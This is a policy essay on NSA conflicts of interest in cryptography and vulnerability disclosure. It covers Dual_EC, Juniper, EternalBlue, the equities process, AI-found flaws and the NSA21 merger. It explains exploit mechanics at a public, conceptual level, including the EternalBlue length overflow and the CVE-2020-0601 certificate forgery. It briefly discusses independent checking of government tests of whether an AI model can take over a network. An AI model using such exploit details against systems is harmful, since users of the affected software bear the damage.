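Members of X9 knew by 2005 that a trapdoor was possible. Two researchers at the cryptography company Certicom had applied for a patent that described it and showed how to avoid it. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and that existing devices already used them. The committee and NIST compromised by letting users generate their own points, but a product still had to include the NSA's points to get a government certificate. Preneel thought the argument about existing devices was very weak, because two machines never need to produce the same random numbers, so changing the point Q would not have broken anything.

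In the spring of 2006, academics found a separate fault. The output was measurably biased, which should have disqualified any random number generator. Releasing fewer bytes per block would have fixed the bias, but the NSA said this was unnecessary and NIST accepted that, as Felten recounts in the report to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The change would also have closed the trapdoor, because an attacker who sees fewer than about 26 of the 32 bytes has too many candidates to try. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the bias still in it.

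### Warning, leak and withdrawal

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the possible trapdoor in a short conference talk. They added that they were not accusing NIST of putting it there on purpose. That November, Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and it kept the standard.

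Bernstein and colleagues point out that dozens of certified products included Dual_EC and that RSA's BSAFE library used it by default. Cryptographers had assumed it was too slow and suspect for anyone to use.

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The reports described Bullrun, the NSA's secret programme for defeating encryption, and the related SIGINT Enabling Project, which cost $250 million a year. The project's stated aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards. The *Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness found in 2007. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft revised standard.

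Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that made Dual_EC the default in BSAFE. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, gave a different explanation for the default, though both accounts could be true. He said the company increasingly sold its encryption tools to the federal government and its suppliers and had to meet certification requirements.

### Juniper and the replaced constant

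Ronald Rivest of MIT, who also sat on the review panel, thought the trapdoor "somewhat clever" because only its creator could use it, as long as the secret didn't leak. Felten disagreed, arguing that the trapdoor also made users less secure against criminals and foreign intelligence services. An incident disclosed the following year supports Felten's view.

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of network devices that companies and the US government used to link their offices over encrypted connections. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues analysed years of ScreenOS releases to find out what had happened, and published the results in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later journal version, describes the sequence of events.

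Juniper had added Dual_EC in 2008, using its own Q instead of the NSA's. It later told customers that this was safe, partly because a second generator reprocessed the output. But the second generator never ran, because another part of the program set its loop counter to the final value before the loop began. The laboratory that certified the product missed the mistake. The 2008 release also lengthened a number that each device sends unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper the 30 bytes that the attack needs. Juniper has never explained how these changes came to be made together.

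In 2012 somebody got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. Whoever held the d that matched the new Q could then decrypt the traffic. Nobody noticed for three years, because the output looked as random as before. To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q and decrypted their test connections. Juniper's first repair was to restore the old Q.

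The intruder has not been publicly identified. Because the original Q was Juniper's own, the case does not show that anyone stole a secret from the NSA. It does show a weakness in the "nobody but us" argument for trapdoors that depend on a key. An agency might guard its key perfectly and still lose its advantage, because an intruder who can edit the product can replace the public value that matches the agency's key with one that matches their own.

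### What is known about the NSA's intent

Emails and NIST's account show that the NSA supplied Dual_EC and the two points, and that it argued against changes that would have removed the trapdoor. Johnson's email is evidence that the agency also blocked an open method of choosing Q. The leaked budget document shows that the NSA had a programme for weakening commercial encryption. The mathematics proves that whoever chose the points could have kept d.

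No published document proves that the NSA kept d or used it to read anyone's traffic. People who have studied the case disagree. Rivest thought the standard "almost certainly" contained a back door for the NSA. Felten thought this highly likely, but believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Preneel wrote of clever manipulation by the NSA but found too little evidence to say whether NIST was complicit. Lipner saw no clear signs that NIST or the NSA had deliberately tried to undermine the generator. Project Bullrun, a website run by researchers who worked out the attacks, leaves open whether the back door was intentional.

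Rivest and Felten's reading is an inference, but it is much more plausible than an innocent explanation. In the innocent case, the NSA might have generated Q from a private key out of habit and then destroyed the key. But it would also have needed reasons unrelated to the trapdoor to stop a contractor from discussing a better method and to resist a simple repair for the bias, while it was paying for a programme to influence standards.

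### What the 2014 review found and what NIST changed

After the leaks, NIST's director asked the institute's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to examine how NIST develops encryption standards. The committee recruited seven outside experts, who each wrote a report. They praised NIST's candour but did not see everything. The NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the panel could read it, and nobody from the NSA attended the panel's one full-day meeting.

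Felten found that NIST had nobody on staff with expertise in elliptic curves when it evaluated Dual_EC. Its few cryptographers were short of time, concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood, and left the rest to the NSA. A NIST employee told the panel that the institute had asked whether it thought Dual_EC had a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise anything that could have one.

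The formal arrangements also favoured the NSA. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and under a 1989 agreement a joint working group with equal numbers from each agency reviewed NIST's security techniques before publication. If the two sides could not agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and NIST could not act until the dispute was settled. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto. A 2010 revision dropped the escalation procedure but kept the review.

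The committee advised NIST to hire more experts, hold open competitions where possible, and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. Its model was the public contest, with entries from around the world, in which NIST had chosen the Advanced Encryption Standard, the successor to DES. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, with all communications between NIST and the NSA on the public record. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer, treated the NSA's dual mission as a conflict of interest whether or not any misconduct had occurred. Her suggested safeguards included disclosing where the agency's contributions came from, giving them an independent second review, and excluding the agency from final decisions about its own proposals.

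Nobody on the panel wanted NIST to stop consulting the NSA. The NSA had also replaced its own SHA-0, a flawed method for computing digital fingerprints of files, with a better one, SHA-1, but it never published the technical reason for the change.

NIST (2015) replied that it had put another $6 million into its cryptographic work and would disclose all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It had removed Dual_EC from the draft standard, created an appeals procedure and promised to revise its agreement with the NSA. It did not propose changing its legal duty to consult the agency.

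These reforms could not remove every suspicion. In the late 1990s the NSA had also supplied the starting values, or seeds, for elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. A fixed procedure turns each seed into a curve, so the agency could not choose a curve directly. But if it secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak, it could have found one by trying about a million seeds. Felten had no evidence that it did this but could not rule it out. NIST answered that it knew of no attack on the curves and would consider new ones. Drawing the seeds in public would have been easy at the time and would have prevented this suspicion.

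### Independence and expertise in AI testing

In 2006 NIST, which now houses CAISI, had the legal authority to remove Dual_EC from its own standard, but it had nobody who could confidently tell the NSA that it was wrong. CAISI's AI testers could end up in the same position. If the NSA reported that a model had failed to take over a test network, a civilian office would need people who could judge whether the NSA's testers gave the model suitable tools and enough attempts, and who could rerun the test themselves. Without them, the office would have to accept the result despite its formal independence.

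Civilian experts would also need access to what they are checking. Shumow and Ferguson could find the trapdoor from outside the government because the published standard included the algorithm and both points. Even an excellent civilian team could not check the NSA's classified AI benchmark that way unless the agency shared it.

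## EternalBlue and the process for deciding which flaws to disclose

The NSA is as secretive about its decisions on individual software flaws as it is about its AI benchmark. Outsiders know a good deal about one of those decisions only because someone stole the NSA's exploit for that flaw and published it in 2017, and two destructive worms then used it.

### A Windows flaw and two worms

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for an exploit against SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files over a network. It relied on an arithmetic error in how Windows handled a list of file attributes that another computer sent along with the list's length. Windows worked out how much of the list was valid, set aside space for that part, and wrote the corrected length over the old one, but it replaced only the lower half of the number's bits. A list that declared 65,536 bytes, of which 65,373 were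 valid, ended up with a recorded length of 130,909. Windows then copied far more data than the space could hold, and the overflow let an attacker run instructions in the core of the operating system. The exploit worked without anyone at the target clicking on anything, so it was well suited to a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself.

The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. The paper's sources recalled discussions about whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft, but former employees told the *New York Times* two years later that the agency had never seriously considered doing so. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool. A group called the Shadow Brokers had been publishing NSA exploits since August 2016. One early exploit extracted passwords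 from Cisco firewalls that Cisco had stopped selling in 2009 but that, as Schneier noted, were still in use. In January 2017 the group advertised a set of Windows tools. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, with about 19,000 appointments cancelled. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

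NotPetya followed on 27 June, hidden in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The two governments attributed it to the Russian military. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion worldwide, of which the shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. NotPetya also stole passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to enter computers that had the patch, so EternalBlue accounts for only part of the damage.

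Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued after the two worms that governments should not disclose every flaw they hold. In a passage that Schneier quotes in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Ledgett divides the responsibility among vendors, customers who fail to update, and those who discover flaws. He says discoverers who keep flaws for national security must "adequately safeguard them". WannaCry's victims did have a patch available, but a hospital with thousands of machines may need more than two months to install one, and a warning in 2012 would have given it five years. The NSA also failed to meet Ledgett's condition, because it didn't keep the exploit safe.

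The NSA may have lost tools earlier as well. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group was using a variant of NSA tools by March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers released them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traffic captured during an NSA attack. A secret flaw can therefore be stolen or captured in use as well as rediscovered, and an agency that estimates only the risk of rediscovery will set *p* too low in the inequality given earlier. The NSA's *w*, the share of the harm it counts, may also have been low, because an American agency has little institutional reason to count harm abroad, such as the cancelled appointments in England.

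### How the equities process works

The United States had no formal procedure for agencies to weigh such risks together until 2010, when it created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Before then, according to Jason Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the NSA had a strong internal process based on intelligence gained and lost. The VEP went mostly unused for some years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Kim Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that its reviews did not reach the National Security Council. If the *Post* has its dates right, the NSA was already using EternalBlue in that period. Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the process has worked since then.

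The Trump administration published a revised charter in November 2017, when, as The Washington Times (2017) reported, people were worried about the loss of classified hacking tools. The U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) puts the public's interest in cybersecurity first and calls for disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The procedure runs as follows:

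1. An agency learns of a zero-day from its own staff, a contractor or a foreign partner. It sends a description to the secretariat and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any that have a stake get five business days to agree or object.
3. If one objects, experts from the agencies concerned have seven business days to look for a compromise. Failing that, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it cannot agree.
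4. An agency that loses the vote has five business days to contest the result, which then goes up to the National Security Council.
5. After a decision to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally informs the vendor within seven business days. After a decision to keep it, the board looks again every year, and sooner if it learns that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw.

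The board has members from ten bodies: the departments of Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury and Commerce; the CIA; the Office of the Director of National Intelligence; and the White House budget office. It has no members from outside the government.

The charter's criteria for defence cover how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do and whether users would install a patch. For offence, members consider how valuable the flaw is against priority targets, whether other means would work as well and whether disclosure would expose past operations. They also consider relations with American companies and with other countries, which is the closest the list comes to considering harm to a foreign institution such as an English hospital. The charter sets no weights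 or formula, and Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who founded Luta Security, told Zetter that no reliable formula exists. Even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices or banking machines contain a piece of its code.

The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy. It can tell only selected organisations, restrict how agencies use the flaw, publish a way to block attacks without describing the flaw, or inform the vendor by "indirect means", a phrase the charter does not explain.

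Agencies do not have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms, but they must report it to the chair and tell the other members how many such flaws there are. Zetter explains that a seller would want such an agreement because it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception is bad for security because it covers flaws that other buyers may already have.

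The NSA serves as the secretariat. It receives every submission, notifies the other agencies, organises the expert discussions and keeps the records. This gives it no extra vote, and the other agencies can outvote it, which is a stronger check than the mere consultation that the June 2026 order requires before the NSA director rules on an AI model. But it does mean that one of the board's most interested participants also handles the paperwork on which everybody else relies. (Britain has its own equities process, which GCHQ runs.)

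### What the published numbers leave out

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Vendors had already fixed some of the rest, and the agency held others back for national security. A former White House official, quoted in a report carried by Lincoln Daily News, called it "a reasonable assumption" that the NSA had used many of the disclosed flaws to gather intelligence before disclosing them. The agency declined to comment.

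The latest unclassified count comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws it had decided to keep in earlier years. The law also calls for the number that vendors then patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Zetter adds that the law required unclassified counts going back to 2018, and that only this one had come out.

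The appendix gives no figure for flaws kept, but the ten reconsidered cases allow a rough guess. If 2023 was a typical year and the stock of secret flaws stayed about the same size, the government must have kept at least ten new flaws to replace the ten it gave up. At first review, it would then have disclosed at most 29 out of 39 flaws, or 74%, and it could still truthfully say that it eventually discloses more than 90%. But 2023 may have been unusual, and the rate at first review may have been much higher. The published figures fit either account, which is a problem in itself, because they count a flaw that an agency exploits for six years and then reports the same as one it reports within a week.

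Percentages also count all flaws equally. An agency that reported nine obscure bugs and kept EternalBlue would have a disclosure rate of 90%. Neither figure includes the flaws that agencies exempt from review, or shows how often the agencies with hackers outvote those without, which an aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained about to Zetter.

Healey estimated that the NSA had dozens of flaws in its stock, Fortune reported. His estimate is still useful because it drew on interviews and budget information as well as official statements. If he was right, the NSA's stock was small in 2016, and EternalBlue shows that even one flaw from a small stock can cause great damage.

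### How soon others find the same flaw

The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how often others discover it too, and two studies from 2017 give very different rates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits it had developed or acquired between 2002 and 2016. On average a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became publicly known. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In any one year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

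In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris collected records of more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the encryption library OpenSSL and the phone operating system Android, and counted how often two or more people had reported the same one. They put the rate at 15 to 20% a year.

If these rates stayed constant, others would still not have found about 75% of flaws after five years at RAND's rate, compared with 33 to 44% at the rate of 15 to 20% a year. In the invented example used earlier, society wanted disclosure once the yearly chance of rediscovery passed 3.3%, but the agency only once it passed 13.3%. RAND's rate falls between the two thresholds, so the agency would keep the flaw secret even though society would want it disclosed. At 15 to 20%, even the biased agency would disclose it.

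Much of the gap probably arises because the studies measured different things. RAND's flaws came from specialists who wanted exploits that would last, so they had reason to prefer obscure ones. RAND's researchers could also see only public disclosures. If a Chinese team had found the same flaw and kept it secret, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered, so 5.7% is more of a floor than an estimate. The other sample came from popular programs whose makers invite bug reports and often pay for them, so many people were looking in the same places, and some of the flaws would never have made useful weapons. The RAND sample is a closer match for the NSA's best exploits, though the larger study is a better guide to ordinary browser bugs. EternalBlue apparently went five years without public rediscovery, which is consistent with RAND's average.

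The government could help to settle the question from its own records. It knows whether it disclosed those ten flaws in 2023 because somebody else had started using them. Zetter points out that knowing this would help outsiders estimate the "collision rate", but the appendix doesn't give reasons for the disclosures.

### The flaw the NSA reported in 2020

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, and publicly credited the NSA with reporting it. The flaw was in how Windows checked the certificates that identify websites and programs. A trusted authority signs each certificate with a secret number *d*, and anyone can check the signature with the authority's public point Q. The two are related by Q = *d*G, where G is a starting point fixed by a standard. Windows 10 checked that the Q in a certificate matched an authority it trusted, but in some cases it did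 not check G. A forger could therefore set G equal to Q, which made the matching secret number 1, since Q = 1 × Q, and use that number to sign certificates in the authority's name.

An attacker could have used this flaw to disguise malicious software as a genuine update or to impersonate a secure website. It would also have been a valuable tool for the NSA. Microsoft said it had seen no attacks that used the flaw, and many people praised the agency for reporting it. In 2021 Microsoft also credited the NSA with reporting serious flaws in Exchange, its email server.

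Not everyone was persuaded that the agency had changed. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* took the episode as a reminder of how hard it is to balance attack and defence. The NSA may also have acted out of self-interest. American government offices ran Windows 10 in huge numbers, so much of the potential harm would have fallen on the NSA's own government. The flaw was also simple to exploit. Researchers published working forgeries within about two days of the patch, so the agency could not have expected to be the only one who knew about it for long. A self-interested agency would therefore have disclosed this flaw. The case is good evidence against the claim that the NSA hoards everything it finds, but a flaw that was harder to find and already producing intelligence would have been a tougher test of its willingness to disclose.

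### What AI changes

The VEP was designed for flaws that people found slowly, but finding them is no longer the slow part. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and that models found them in ones and tens through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then found over 500 after its release in February 2026, and Mythos found thousands of serious ones. By July, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found 6,202 flaws rated high or critical in more than 1,000 open-source projects. About 90% of those that people had checked were real. The year's total of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

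Repairs lag far behind discoveries. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, by Moussouris, reported in July that developers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws listed on Anthropic's public dashboard. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in the company's ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

If an agency ran a model like Mythos on common software and sent 5,000 flaws a year to the board, its members would have to handle about 20 every working day, each with its own five-day deadline. They would probably sort the flaws by category or have software sort them, so whoever wrote the sorting rules would make many of the judgements. The familiar disclosure percentage would also mislead more, because an agency could report a rate of 91% whether it added about four flaws a year to its stock (9% of 40) or 450 (9% of 5,000).

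Rediscovery should become more common as more people search with similar models, although neither of the 2017 studies can show by how much. That strengthens the argument for disclosure. But disclosure has also become riskier, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the patched code with the old code. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit within minutes. The charter's question about whether users will install the patch therefore matters more than it did in 2017.

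In the longer run AI may make flaws scarce. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green that software companies could use AI to find and fix their own bugs before anyone can exploit them. Police and intelligence agencies that depend on hacking tools would then have fewer ways in. They would value each remaining flaw more highly, which would raise *v* at the same time as AI raised *p*. So faster rediscovery may not by itself lead agencies to disclose more.

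### Flaws found during a government test

Suppose NSA testers test an unreleased model on a popular email program and the model finds a zero-day. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw that is not publicly known, and that wording covers flaws found by a company's model as well as by an employee. On a plain reading, the testers have to submit the flaw.

The exception for non-disclosure agreements makes this less certain. The June order puts the government's early access to models under "use, and nondisclosure requirements". If those terms protect only the developer's secrets, such as how the model works, they should not apply to a flaw in another company's email program. If they cover everything the model produces during the test, an agency could argue that the flaw is exempt from the VEP. The order does not mention the VEP, so whether the exception applies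 depends on the wording of each agreement.

Disclosure also depends on who sees the results. If the developer's staff receive a copy, they can report the flaw to the email company themselves, after which the NSA can no longer keep it secret. In a classified test, the developer may never learn what its model found. A clause could require testers to submit such flaws to the VEP and prevent the agreement from being used to exempt them. The flaws would then be reviewed even if the developer never learned of them, without revealing anything about the benchmark.

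AI companies already make similar decisions about which flaws to disclose. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private version of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). (Buchanan, one of the two guests, advises Anthropic.) A company that knows of thousands of unpatched flaws has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before publishing. It doesn't need the flaws for spying, which removes one conflict of interest, but it must still consider its customers and reputation.

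### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The June order also told the Treasury, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA's director and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency), to set up a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It is meant to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, check that reported flaws are real, and get the most urgent patches out first. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that Gold Eagle will use Mythos and other closed models to look for flaws. Outside reports come in through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

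In principle, a clearinghouse that exists to get flaws fixed, under a department with no hacking mission, is a useful counterweight to the NSA. Critics doubt that the Treasury's clearinghouse has the means to be one. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the institute's coordination centre has too few analysts for a programme of this size, and that the Treasury lacks both a mandate to coordinate such reports and working relationships with researchers and vendors. Alex Stamos, security chief of the company Corridor, would rather restore the staff of CISA, to which Congress had given the job. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. As with NIST and Dual_EC, civilian control may achieve little without enough civilian experts.

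Gold Eagle also gathers unpatched flaws in one place, and an intruder who copied the collection could obtain many flaws like the one EternalBlue exploited. Moussouris's article mentions that CISA, which helps to run the clearinghouse, had left the keys to some of its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by sending each flaw to the software's maintainers quickly and keeping only what it needs to track the repair.

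Companies also have reason for caution because the order does not forbid participating agencies from using a reported flaw before a patch is released. Nothing suggests that any agency has done this, but the NSA helped to shape the clearinghouse, and the NSA's parent department contributes to it. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the project's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share what it finds. An explicit ban on offensive use of submissions would limit the NSA only slightly, since it can search for flaws itself, and would give companies a firmer assurance than goodwill.

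### Proposals to reform the process

Critics wanted to take the VEP's secretariat away from the NSA long before AI could find zero-days. In 2016, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council, proposed moving it to the Department of Homeland Security and barring agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements that prevent them from reporting a flaw. The 2017 charter adopted neither idea. Five days after WannaCry began, members of both parties in Congress introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the process into law with the Secretary of Homeland Security as chair, but the bill did not pass.

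Most of the VEP is therefore still policy, which a president can change without Congress. The law requires reports to the intelligence committees, including notice of changes, but it does not require the government to favour disclosure. Healey told Zetter that the Trump administration, which had promised more offensive operations, could easily make secrecy the default.

AI has revived debate about the disclosure process. In the article cited earlier under Daniel's name, Healey and Daniel argued in September 2026 that the process must change because AI is finding so many flaws. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) describes a policy paper that the security company took to a White House consultation in June. The paper calls for an updated VEP, clear leadership by CISA and independent checks on what AI models can do. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability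 Disclosure in the Age of AI*, summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments to treat disclosure as a coordinated international effort and to invest in automated repair. Automated repair would address the backlog, which new voting rules on an equities board cannot do.

Publishing more informative statistics would be a reform with fewer drawbacks. The government could report how many flaws it kept, how long it had kept those it later disclosed, how many it exempted and how many it found with AI, without naming any products. Adversaries would learn roughly how many flaws the government holds. That would do some harm, but not much, since Healey could already estimate the number from public documents and interviews. An inspector general with access to the classified files could then check a sample of the decisions, including whether the NSA had described each flaw fairly to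 the other agencies before they voted.

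## The 2013 proposal to split the NSA and the 2016 merger

Most proposals to reform the equities process would leave the NSA's attackers and defenders working for the same director. In December 2013 a panel that President Obama had appointed went further and recommended separating them. Obama refused, and in 2016 the agency merged the two sides.

### Why the Review Group wanted a separate defensive agency

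Obama set up the Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies in August 2013, after the first reports based on Snowden's documents. Its members were Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, and the legal scholars Geoffrey Stone, Cass Sunstein and Peter Swire. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013) made 46 recommendations, several of which would have divided up the NSA's jobs, leaving it with foreign intelligence and little else. The Information Assurance Directorate, as the NSA's defensive arm was then called, would have become a separate agency within the Defense Department, and US Cyber Command would have had its own head.

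The report by Clarke and colleagues concluded that the two missions conflicted more fundamentally than before, because the military could no longer fix many of its weaknesses in secret. When the military used its own communications equipment, it could find a flaw, quietly order its personnel to fix it, and go on exploiting the same flaw in an enemy's equipment. By 2013, many military systems ran the same commercial software as banks and power companies. Nobody can secretly order thousands of companies to install a patch, so a defender who warns them also warns the adversary, and the agency can no longer exploit the flaw.

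They also expected the attackers to win such conflicts too often. Hackers who have found a way into a product may be reluctant to see it patched. And, as Anderson had argued in 2001, superiors notice successful attacks more than steady defensive work.

The last part of the argument was about trust. The defenders need the cooperation of private companies, which own most of the critical infrastructure, but experts told the panel that people doubted the NSA's commitment to defence. The report also cited two forecasts of what foreign distrust could cost American cloud companies by 2016, one of $21.5 billion and the other of up to $180 billion. These forecasts differ eightfold, so neither is a reliable estimate. Both also concerned surveillance in general, so moving the defenders could have recovered only part of the loss.

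The panel accepted that attackers and defenders learn from each other, and said that they "could and must" keep collaborating after a split. But it did not describe in its recommendation how two agencies with separate chiefs would do so. The panel would have preferred to put the defenders in the Department of Homeland Security, but it expected Congress to resist moving them out of the defence budget, so it proposed a new defence agency.

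The panel also recommended that the government support encryption standards and not undermine them or weaken commercial software. It seems to have relied heavily on the NSA's word on this subject. The report says the agency had "made clear" that it did not engineer vulnerabilities into the encryption algorithms that guard global commerce. That is hard to reconcile with Dual_EC, which NIST had advised against using three months earlier. The panel published that assurance even though its members included a former deputy director of the CIA, which suggests that an outside review of the NSA's AI verdicts would also need the means to check what the agency told it.

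### What Obama accepted and refused

The White House refused to separate the NSA and Cyber Command on 13 December 2013, before the public had seen the report. The report is dated 12 December, and officials leaked parts of it that night. Carney (2013), in *White House Refuses to Split NSA, CYBERCOM*, quotes a spokeswoman who said that separate heads would need "elaborate procedures" to coordinate and avoid building the same capabilities twice. The decision also ruled out a civilian NSA director, because a military officer has to lead Cyber Command.

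Swire later said the White House had told the panel that it had taken about 70% of the recommendations "in letter or in spirit", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *White House Accepted Bulk of NSA Reforms*. Two years after the report, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, gave a much lower estimate of 29%. Its *Presidential Review Scorecard* grades each recommendation from 0 to 1 for how far the government had carried it out, and the grades add up to 13.25 out of 46. All four recommendations on the NSA's structure and leadership got zero. That was slightly harsh, because in 2014 Congress had made the director's post subject to Senate confirmation, as the panel wanted.

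The scorecard may have been generous in giving full marks for the recommendation on zero-days. The panel wanted the government to have nearly all such flaws patched quickly and to use one only briefly, in rare and urgent cases. Officials told the *New York Times* that Obama had decided the NSA should reveal "major flaws" in most circumstances, with an exception for clear national security or law enforcement needs. Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith pointed out in Lawfare's *Did President Obama Accept Recommendation 30?* that Obama's policy left out lesser flaws and added law enforcement as a reason for secrecy. Intelligence officials had objected that giving up zero-days would be "unilateral disarmament".

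Obama was thus more willing to change the rules for using flaws than to change who the defenders worked for. The rules left broad exceptions, and the NSA's director continued to lead both missions.

### The case for merging and the case against

In February 2016 the NSA (2016) announced a two-year reorganisation called NSA21. It abolished the Signals Intelligence and Information Assurance directorates and combined their operational staff in a new Directorate of Operations. Much of the defenders' remaining technical work went to a Directorate of Capabilities. Volz (2016) noted in *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations* that the presidential panel had advised the agency to concentrate on foreign intelligence.

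Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, complained that the agency had built two "cylinders of excellence" with "walls of granite between them", according to The Washington Post's *NSA plans major revamp, merging offensive and defensive wings*. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director, defended the merger more fully in CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*. Inglis argued that friends and adversaries now share one global network, so the offensive and defensive teams should each use what the other learns. For example, a team that finds a new hacking tool on a foreign server could tell the defenders what to look for at home the same day. Inglis also thought the merger would make the much larger intelligence side answerable for defence as well as its own work.

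Dickie George, a former head of the defensive directorate, tried to reassure critics by saying that the technical experts on both sides had always shared techniques. If so, the NSA had less to gain from the merger than Rogers suggested, because the division between the directorates had not kept the experts apart. His account also suggests that the Review Group's plan could have worked only if the experts had kept sharing techniques after the split into two agencies.

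The critics' main worry was that the intelligence side would absorb the defenders. The *Post* reported that the defensive directorate had about 3,000 people and the intelligence side eight times as many, in a passage reproduced in emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016). The historian Matthew Aid told CyberScoop that the intelligence side was only about twice as large. By these estimates, the defenders would have made up between a ninth and a third of the combined staff. Inglis called the worry fair and urged the agency's leaders to protect the smaller group's expertise. Curtis Dukes, who led the defenders, saw an "imbalance" between spending on attack and defence, in remarks published by the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing.

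Jason Healey, who had worked at the NSA, attacked the merger plan most directly, in The Christian Science Monitor's *How NSA reorganization could squander remaining trust*. Google and Sony had asked the agency for technical help, and Healey questioned whether executives could still assure their boards that company data would not end up in a spy's database. As director, Michael Hayden had kept the defenders separate because the agency needed a group that was committed to defence "and was seen to be". Healey preferred to make the defenders the core of an independent cyber agency, which he thought the merger would make almost impossible.

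The most damaging cases from the NSA's past support creating an independent agency more than they support keeping separate directorates within the NSA. The agency had a separate defensive directorate in 2006, when NIST standardised Dual_EC, and during most of the years in which the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue. In both cases the attackers and defenders still worked for the same director, who could settle disputes in favour of attack. A merger could still make matters worse by leading staff below the director to settle more disagreements themselves.

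Matishak reported in September 2026 that many current and former officials had come to see NSA21 as a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. These officials spoke anonymously, and their criticism was about management. It does not show whether the merger changed how often the agency put attack ahead of defence.

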